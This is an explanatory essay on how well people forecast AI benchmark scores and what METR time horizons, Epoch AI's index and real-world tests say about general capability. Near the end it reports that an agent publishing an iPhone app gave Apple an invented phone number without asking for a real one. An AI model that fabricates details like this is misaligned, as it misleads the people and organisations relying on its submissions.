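Some people who expect fast progress overestimated scores more often. Ajeya Cotra, who placed third in the survey, writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. At the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Jonas Vollmer overestimated SWE-bench Verified, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen overestimated RE-Bench, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. All three men still finished in roughly the top 10% of the survey. But in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra says that her January forecasts of time horizons for software engineering in 2026 already looked much too low.

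Experts in another survey gave forecasts that almost immediately proved too low. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters (generalists with strong track records). In November and December 2025, it asked them to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 was found to have scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

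A reader's comment on that article makes the forecasting error look smaller. The set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five solved. When the institute asked its question, each of the top four models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 then solved two that no model had solved before. The median expert forecast of 14% was still too low, but only by about three problems.

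### Why straight lines fail

Comparing forecast errors in percentage points is a little unfair because percentage scores can't go below 0 or above 100. A forecast of 12.7% can be at most 12.7 points too high, but it can be 87.3 points too low. For a forecast of 88%, the larger possible error is being too high.

The limits also mean that scores can't follow a straight line for long, so forecasters often use log-odds instead. If *p* is the share of questions a model gets right, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*). They are 0 at a score of 50%, very large and negative near 0%, and very large and positive near 100%. In the formula behind Epoch AI's index, the log-odds of a model's score equal *a*(*C* − *D*), where *a* is the benchmark's slope, *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The log-odds on a given benchmark therefore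 rise at a steady rate if capability does.

Suppose the best score on a new test is 2% and the log-odds rise by 1 every two months. At 2% the odds are 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204, and adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.718. After two months they are 0.0555, which is a score of 5%. A forecaster who draws a straight line through those two scores will soon be far too low:

| Month | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
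|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise in log-odds | 2% | 5% | 13% | 29% | 53% | 75% | 89% |
| Straight line through the first two scores | 2% | 5% | 9% | 12% | 15% | 18% | 22% |

A line drawn through later scores has the opposite problem and predicts scores that are too high. The scores at months 6 and 8 are nearly 24 points apart, so a line through them reaches 100% at month 12 and 124% at month 14.

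Log-odds also make forecast errors on different benchmarks easier to compare. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 13 points too low on OSWorld, but both errors are about 0.6 in log-odds. The 2022 error on MATH is 1.9 in log-odds, so it was large on either scale.

A forecaster who knows the shape of the curve still has to estimate how fast scores will move along it. If the log-odds in the example rose by 0.5 every two months, the score at month 12 would be 29% instead of 89%, and if they rose by 1.5, it would be over 99%. Early scores are a poor guide to that rate. On a test with 48 questions, the difference between solving one and solving two is 0.7 in log-odds, or about six weeks of progress in the example, and a model can easily gain or lose one question by luck. The forecaster also has to estimate where the curve will level off,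 which will be below 100% if some of the questions are faulty.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath shows most of these difficulties in one benchmark. Epoch AI released it in November 2024 with 300 unpublished problems in three tiers of difficulty, and leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. The mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might take several years to solve the hardest ones. In July 2025 Epoch AI added a harder tier of 50 problems. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of these, each turning a few weeks of research into a question whose answer a program can check.

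When FrontierMath Tier 4 came out, the best model scored about 5%, and Epoch AI said some of the problems might remain unsolved for decades. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem in the tier that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. This account comes from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news site 量子位.

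Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, were betting on the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by the end of 2026. In a copy of Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* from May, their median forecast was about 68%. They thought a score of 60% to 80% most likely and gave only a 4% chance to 90% or more.

The choice of curve changed the forecast considerably. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% in March 2026. A straight line from 5% in July 2025 through that score reaches about 77% by the end of December 2026, while a steady rise in log-odds through the same two scores reaches about 92%. The traders' forecasts were closer to the straight line, though some traders may have had other reasons for caution. Both methods projected too slow a rise, with the straight line giving 63% for September and the log-odds curve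 giving 79%.

Part of the remaining difference arose because the test had changed. After an audit, Epoch AI released a new version in June 2026 that corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). Two of the remaining 43 are public and don't count towards the score, so 97.6% means 40 of 41 problems solved.

The correction alone could have raised scores a lot. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 private problems in the old version. If all 19 faulty problems were among those 48 and it got none of them right, it solved 18 of the 29 sound problems, or 62%. If it then did equally well on the corrected problems, its score would have risen from 38% to about 62% without any improvement in the model. This is close to the most the correction could explain, and it still leaves a rise of more than 35 points in six months.

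Epoch AI had also changed the test before that. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in November 2025 Epoch AI raised the number of tokens a model could use tenfold, because models kept running out. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a fault in its grading of one problem and an error in the wording of another, and raised several models' scores. Even a forecaster who had predicted the models' abilities perfectly would have needed to predict these changes to get the scores right.

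Random variation between runs adds a smaller error. On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) in each of two runs, but the sets differed, and it solved eight (17%) at least once. People sometimes confuse the score from one run with the share solved at least once. Every Tier 4 problem now has at least one correct AI solution, but this doesn't mean that any model solves them all in a single attempt.

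### Questions that models have already failed

Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions that leading models had got wrong. Choosing questions this way guarantees a low first score and makes later gains look faster than general progress.

To see why, suppose experts write 1,000 questions. A model always gets 500 right, always gets 200 wrong, and has a 50% chance on each of the other 300, so its average score is 65%. The organizers test it once and keep only the roughly 350 questions it gets wrong: the 200 it always misses and about 150 it missed by chance. Its score on this new exam is therefore 0%. But if it takes the exam again, it will get about 75 of those 150 right and score about 21%, even though the model hasn't changed.

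Suppose a better model can answer all 300 of the uncertain questions and 40 of the 200 impossible ones. It scores 84% on the full set, 19 points more than the old model. On the exam it scores 190 out of 350, or 54%. The improvement is real, but anyone who saw only the exam would greatly overestimate it, and 21 of the 54 points would have appeared without any improvement.

So a forecaster needs more than the exam's own scores. The simplest check is to rerun the original models on the questions they failed, since any points they gain can't come from progress. Another is to test old and new models on the rejected questions as well, or on a random sample of everything the experts submitted. The best test would use new questions from the same experts, written to the same instructions and not filtered by any model. If the new models also score far higher than the old ones on those, the gain is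 real, at least for that kind of question.

Tier 4 should suffer less from this effect than Humanity's Last Exam does, because its authors aimed for problems that are hard for mathematicians, and the first models to take it got some right. Leaked answers are a more obvious worry. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems in the old version, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. If access to the solutions had raised OpenAI's scores, its models should have done better on the 28. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI didn't find the difference statistically significant, but it is in the wrong direction for a leak. (OpenAI's model may still have had a lot of practice on similar mathematics, which this comparison can't detect.)

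Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. This is only one problem, but it suggests that Astra used the mathematics he intended.

Epoch AI's newest mathematics test starts near zero again. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. This low score is weak evidence that Tier 4 exaggerated Astra's ability, because it follows largely from the choice of problems. Bloom picked them from 652 open problems partly for their difficulty, and any that an AI had already solved were excluded because they were no longer open. A quick rise in the score over the next year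 would need the same checks.

### Forecasts of several years

A benchmark may be saturated before the date of a forecast made three or four years ahead. The Hypermind forecasters expected a MATH score of 52% in 2025, but the best model had almost reached that by June 2022. Tier 4 went from new to saturated in 14 months, so we would learn almost nothing from a correct July 2025 forecast for July 2028, because any prediction near 100% would be correct. The score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7% in six months, even in the foundation's standard harness.

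Replacing the questions keeps a benchmark useful for longer but makes forecasts harder to judge. Under Manifold's rules, a new version of Tier 4 counts if it has "comparable difficulty", so a person has to decide whether a test with 19 faults corrected or removed is as hard as the old one. Metaculus annulled the Tier 4 part of *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, its question on scores before September 2026, probably because Epoch AI had replaced the problems. It gave results for three other benchmarks.

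LiveCodeBench Pro changes its problems regularly, so the experts who forecast 33% for 2030 were predicting scores on problems that nobody had written yet. They were also forecasting the best score so far, which can rise through luck but never fall. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem and is tested on 15 new problems every quarter. It has a 16% chance of solving five or more (at least 33%) in one quarter, but a 51% chance of doing so at least once in a year.

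Rules about tools can affect a benchmark score as much as the questions do. Steinhardt's forecasting question about MATH didn't allow calculators, and the best score that counted in June 2023 was 69.6%. Within weeks, a version of GPT-4 that could run code had reached 84.3%, so a forecaster who misread the rule could have been wrong by about 15 points. In a comment on Steinhardt's results, one reader defended the ban, arguing that a model with a calculator can solve many AIME problems by trying all 1,000 possible answers.

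For longer forecasts, it makes more sense to predict when a test will reach some score, say 90%, than its score in a distant year. A prediction of March 2027 can be wrong by a month or by three years, and the size of the error stays informative after the test has saturated. Another option is to forecast a scale that allows for changes of benchmark, such as Epoch AI's index. Cotra predicted that the index would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026, which she estimated implied a score of about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. She then lowered her forecast to about 80% because progress usually slows near saturation. But the index's curve already flattens as scores approach 100%, so she counted the slowdown twice unless she was allowing for faulty questions. By June, Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the corrected version of those tiers, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable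 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

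## What do benchmark trends say about future general capability?

Even an accurate forecast of a benchmark score can leave open what models will be able to do outside the test. Rising scores on many different benchmarks would be strong evidence that AGI is near if each benchmark were a separate sign of general ability, but they are much weaker evidence if the scores are all rising for the same reason. Many people treat rising scores as such evidence, and they often point to how many benchmarks are rising at once.

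### Ten results with one cause

Suppose we think AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in the next ten years, or odds of 1 to 9. Ten benchmark scores then rise sharply, and each rise is twice as likely if AGI will arrive in that time as if it won't. If the results are independent, each one doubles the odds. Together they multiply the odds by 1,024, which raises the chance from 10% to 99%.

But perhaps all ten benchmarks consist of problems whose answers a program can check, and all ten scores rose because developers found a better way to train models on such problems. Once the first score had risen, we would expect the other nine to rise too, whether or not AGI was coming. The ten results may then do little more than double the odds once, raising them to 2 to 9, a probability of 18%.

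Real benchmarks probably fall somewhere between these extremes. If *k* equally informative results all correlate at *r*, they are worth roughly

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent results. The median correlation in Epoch AI's comparison of benchmarks was 0.73. At that correlation, ten results are worth about 1.3 independent ones, which would raise the chance from 10% to 22%. Twenty results would also be worth only about 1.3. (This is a loose guide, because 0.73 describes how similarly the benchmarks rank models, and what matters here is whether they would mislead us about AGI in the same way.)

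If models also improved at something the new training method could not have affected, that would be much stronger evidence, doubling the odds again to 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to put tasks of very different difficulty on one scale by measuring how long they take people. It introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing.

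METR first timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks. The shortest tasks take about a second and the longest take 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). One of the longer tasks is writing code to match payments from different time zones in different currencies, and its instructions are 3,000 words long. METR then gave the tasks to AI models. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* says that each model attempted each task about eight times.

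For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. If a task takes a person a time *t* and the model's horizon is *h*, the chance is

1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*a*)

where *a* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50% whatever the value of *a*. If *a* is 1, the odds of success are simply *h*/*t*. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete 33% of two-hour tasks, 67% of half-hour tasks and 80% of 15-minute tasks.

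The horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a task in minutes.

### The 50% standard

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus rejects both human time as a measure of difficulty and 50% success as the standard. Few employers would keep someone who failed at half of what they tried. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. If the odds of success are inversely proportional to task length, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about seven minutes.

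Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon but has less effect on the trend. Even Witkin's highly critical *Against the METR graph* says that 80% horizons have risen at a similar rate. If horizons double every four months, a horizon that is four times shorter is eight months behind, and one that is 99 times shorter is a little over two years behind. These estimates assume that the curve relating success rate to task length keeps its shape, but a model could get better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

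There are also practical reasons to use 50%. Showing that a model succeeds 99% of the time would take hundreds of attempts at tasks of similar length, and if even 2% of those tasks were faulty, no model could legitimately reach 99%. A model that succeeds half the time can also be useful when failures are easy to detect, as with code that either runs or doesn't, because it can try again. But retrying helps only when failures are due to chance, not when the model always fails on the same tasks.

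The measure's main advantage is that METR can add harder tasks to the same scale once it knows how long they take people. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, argues in Planned Obsolescence that expressing benchmark performance in human time is also the most useful way to make it intuitive. Most readers have some idea of what a day's work involves, but almost none know what a score of 50% on FrontierMath means.

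### How fast is the horizon growing?

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, compared with about 7 for doubling every 131 days and about 17 for every 89 days.

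METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models, though. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. Even if time horizons double every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of the upper limit of its ability.

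The lengths of the long tasks were also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 in its January suite and estimated the rest. The choice of statistical method mattered more as the models' time horizons approached the lengths of the suite's longest tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that correcting one mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that estimates above 16 hours from the same suite are unreliable.

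METR published new evaluations on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, the new tasks include some that are much longer and more open-ended, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The lengths of the longest tasks are again estimates.

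### From time horizons to dates for AGI

A measure built mainly on software tasks has become one of the main inputs to forecasts of AGI. Witkin reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that a METR researcher published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to predict when AI will do nearly all AI research. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes AI companies competing over their scores and investors studying METR's chart.

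To forecast AGI from the chart, one has to extend the trend and choose a horizon that would count as AGI or a step towards it. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, says that METR and others favour a horizon of one month, while the AI Futures Project has extended the 80% horizon to between about 3 and 125 years. The table shows when a model would reach these lengths at 50% success if the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and kept doubling at a steady rate. A year of work here means 2,000 hours.

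| Horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | May 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 3 years of work | Early 2029 | Spring 2031 |
| 125 years of work | Late 2030 | Mid-2034 |

The longest horizon in the table is 1,500 times the shortest, but at the faster rate models would reach it only three and a half years later. Fast exponential growth therefore makes the choice of horizon seem less important than it is. If AGI also requires abilities that these tasks don't test, then no horizon on them is enough for AGI, and none of the dates are right.

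People have drawn very different conclusions from the same METR chart. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an online post, says the recent pace suggests a median of three years to AGI, although it expects the pace to slow. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

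METR acknowledges in its 2025 article on other domains that all the original tasks involved software or research and that AI ability varies greatly between types of task. Witkin lists other differences METR had identified between the tasks and ordinary work: a program can score every task, none involve cooperating or competing with other agents, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. He also objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. That would affect the task lengths in the table more than the rate of doubling, as long as the bias was the same for short and long tasks.

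### Points on a scale

Epoch AI's index covers a wider range of tasks and shows a steadier trend. Its best score has been rising by about 14 to 15 points a year, and Epoch AI calculates that it rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Growth in METR's measure also sped up around that time. Lewis argues that the two measures may share a flaw, in which case they would not be independent signs that AI progress accelerated.

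He argues more broadly that no scale of AI capability has units of equal size. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale. By contrast, if one student gets six out of ten mathematics questions right and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it doesn't follow that she is 50% better.

The formula behind Epoch AI's index assumes that going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 73%, but curves of other shapes fit the scores about as well. Lewis accepts that changing the curve would barely alter the overall picture. His main concern is that people keep replacing the benchmarks with ones that suit the latest models.

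METR's time horizons have a different problem, which is that the same results form an explosive curve on a linear scale and a steady line on a logarithmic one. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability is proportional to minutes, the 426-minute gain was a bigger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone would accept. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, the gain was only about 1.3 doublings.

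Lewis suspects that the exponential may have more to do with people than with AI, because the time people need rises very steeply as a task gets harder. That time also depends on who does the work. METR's own staff were about ten times as fast as the people it had hired when both did tasks from METR's code.

Doublings of an AI's time horizon may not be equal steps in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models' results on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

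### Was there an acceleration in 2024?

Lewis's explanation for the shared acceleration is that models trained to reason at length appeared at about the same time as many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and reasoning. He calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. If Epoch AI's method doesn't fully correct for this, a steady improvement in reasoning will look like an acceleration.

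METR's suite combines very short tasks with longer ones, which may have a similar effect. Suppose a long task has 20 steps and a model has to get all of them right. Raising its success rate on each step from 95% to 98% hardly changes its score on single-step tasks, but raises its chance of completing the long task from 36% to 67%. Scores would therefore rise faster once models reached the longer tasks, even if the underlying improvement stayed steady.

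Lewis says this is far from conclusive, because a real acceleration would fit the same data. He mentions that progress on one benchmark, WeirdML, didn't speed up, but a single exception is weak evidence.

Lee's figures for METR's horizon allow a rough check. The horizon rose from 4 minutes to 40 in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1, doubling about every six months. It then rose to 3 hours in the eight months before GPT-5, doubling in under four months. If Fithian is right, the second increase should have been harder, yet the horizon doubled faster. All of these horizons are also longer than METR's very short tasks, so the change from very short tasks to longer ones can't easily explain the difference. Three models are too few to settle the matter, but some of the acceleration on METR's tasks was probably real.

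### Which claims survive?

Lewis's argument still allows a rough ranking of models, since a model that scores higher than another on nearly everything is probably more capable. It also allows claims about specific tasks, such as that a model can complete half of METR's three-hour software tasks, and forecasts of when a score will reach a given level. But "twice as capable", "halfway to AGI" and "AI progress has doubled" all require a scale with equal units, and no current scale has them.

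Anthropic has a safety threshold that depends on such a claim. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) After examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as a year earlier, at least on easily measured tasks.

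Much of the evidence came from scores on Epoch AI's index, including those of unreleased models. TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the result convincing, but concedes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there was a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. If points on the index don't represent equal amounts of progress, whether there were "two years of progress in one" can depend on which benchmarks are used. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic removed much of it from the public report, so outsiders can't tell how much the conclusion depends on the index.

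### A forecast defined by tests

Forecasters can avoid the problem of units by predicting a definite event. Metaculus asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI, and defines this as a single system that can

- pass a fairly undemanding version of the Turing test;
- get at least 90% on a set of sentences in which it must work out what a pronoun refers to;
- do better than 75% of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam;
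- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen, and explore all 24 rooms of its first level, in under 100 hours of play.

A forecast of this event predicts when one system will have met all the conditions, not when AI will be able to do most jobs or even when it will have the abilities that the tests stand for. The SAT condition, for example, allows fewer than ten past exams in the training data. A developer that trained its model on much of the web would struggle to show it had met this condition, however good the model was at mathematics.

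Correlation has a different effect here than it did with the ten benchmarks. Suppose AI has a 70% chance of passing each of the four tests by some date. If the results are independent, the chance that it passes all four by then is 24%. If one cause drives all the results, the chance could be as high as 70%. A common cause would therefore probably make the Metaculus event happen sooner, but would also make it weaker evidence of general ability.

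The question is useful because people can agree on whether the event has happened, which is rarely true of AGI. Someone forecasting AGI can use the answer, but still has to estimate how long after the tests AGI would arrive.

### Work inside an AI company

The best check on benchmark trends is how models perform outside tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents completed the company's real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

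Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from OpenAI's real tasks contradict METR's trend. He says that the time horizon on those tasks at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's chart predict.

Progress looks faster at 50% success. If we treat the two groups of tasks as taking 3 and 6 hours and fit METR's kind of curve to each month's results, the 50% horizon rises from about 54 minutes in March to 2 hours 20 minutes in October. It doubles about every five months, only a little slower than recent estimates from METR's tasks. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from 13 minutes to 17. Each curve is fitted to just two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the data, but the curves show how Naam could be right about reliability even though the 50% horizon grew this fast.

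The OpenAI horizon is still far shorter than the 12 hours that METR estimated for Opus 4.6 in February. Real work may be harder for models, or the two organizations may have based task lengths on different groups of people. OpenAI's lengths presumably reflect how long tasks take its own researchers, who know its code. If their speed advantage over outsiders matches that of METR's staff, a two-hour task at OpenAI would take an outsider 20 hours, and the gap would disappear. The difference is therefore weak evidence that tests exaggerate what models can do.

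### Code, releases and an iPhone app

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared how much people code with how much software they release. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while releases rose by only 30% and downloads didn't rise to match.

One explanation is that much of the additional code was of little use. Another is that writing code is only part of making software. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast without affecting the rest. The total time falls to 0.36/2.8 + 0.64, or 77% of what it was, so developers can make 30% more releases. We would then expect the study's main figures even if the additional code was good. Downloads are harder to increase, since users have limited time and may not want 30% more programs.

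METR's studies of software engineers also found smaller effects than the scores might suggest. Lewis notes that the time horizon rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, while the measured effect of AI on the engineers' productivity went from about −20% to +20%, with many caveats.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) argues that benchmarks can also make models look less capable than they are. For example, a model may fail because a website blocks automated visitors or because the testers can't afford to let it work for long. The paper recommends giving a model a few long, real tasks, letting people remove incidental obstacles, and reading the records of what the model did.

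In one test, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 built a simple breathing-exercise app for the iPhone and published it in Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write the app, post a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything for review. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times, but only once because of the agent's error, when it lost track of where it had stored some login details. The run cost about $1,000, all but $25 of it spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

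The agent also made mistakes that would not show up in a score for getting the app published. It gave Apple an invented phone number instead of asking for a real one. The app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its picture in the store had obvious formatting errors.

This was a single run of a simple app, so it shows that an agent can do such a job but not how often it would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations like this can't reliably rank models either. Results were uneven across the similar projects they surveyed. Agents built a working C compiler for about $20,000 in one project but failed at basic operations on a graphical screen in another. For tasks that require operating a computer by sight, the estimated time horizon was 40 to 100 times shorter than for text.

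### What explains the gap?

Success on two-to-four-hour tasks from OpenAI's own work roughly doubled, but it should have stayed flat if scores were rising only because developers trained for the tests. Such training may exaggerate the trend without being its main cause. The iPhone app also suggests that messy real-world conditions aren't always a serious obstacle, since the agent got through Apple's forms with little help.

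There is better evidence that models are strongest where the goal is clear and success is easy to check, which is also where benchmarks are easiest to build. Newsroom America reports that in its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor and colleagues cite research finding that many pieces of code that passed SWE-bench's tests would not have satisfied the software's maintainers.

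But models seem to struggle to find new ideas even when those ideas are easy to test. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, a task scored by time in seconds. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best models achieved improvements of only about 1% and 1.5%. Volunteers had already improved the training method dozens of times, and two of the most active said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

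The steps in a job that an agent doesn't do explain another part of the gap. The agent finished its app in 45 minutes, but Apple's part of the process took ten days, so an agent ten times as fast would have published it only about 40 minutes sooner. The figures for coding and releases fit this explanation well, but poor code could also be part of the reason.

These two explanations lead to different forecasts. If models lack judgement, a longer time horizon on software tasks won't bring general capability until their judgement improves too. If other steps in the work are holding back the results, the effects of AI could stay small for years and then grow quickly. In the example where coding is 36% of the work, faster coding alone could raise releases by at most 56%, but they would rise by 180% if AI sped up everything else as much as it had sped up the coding.
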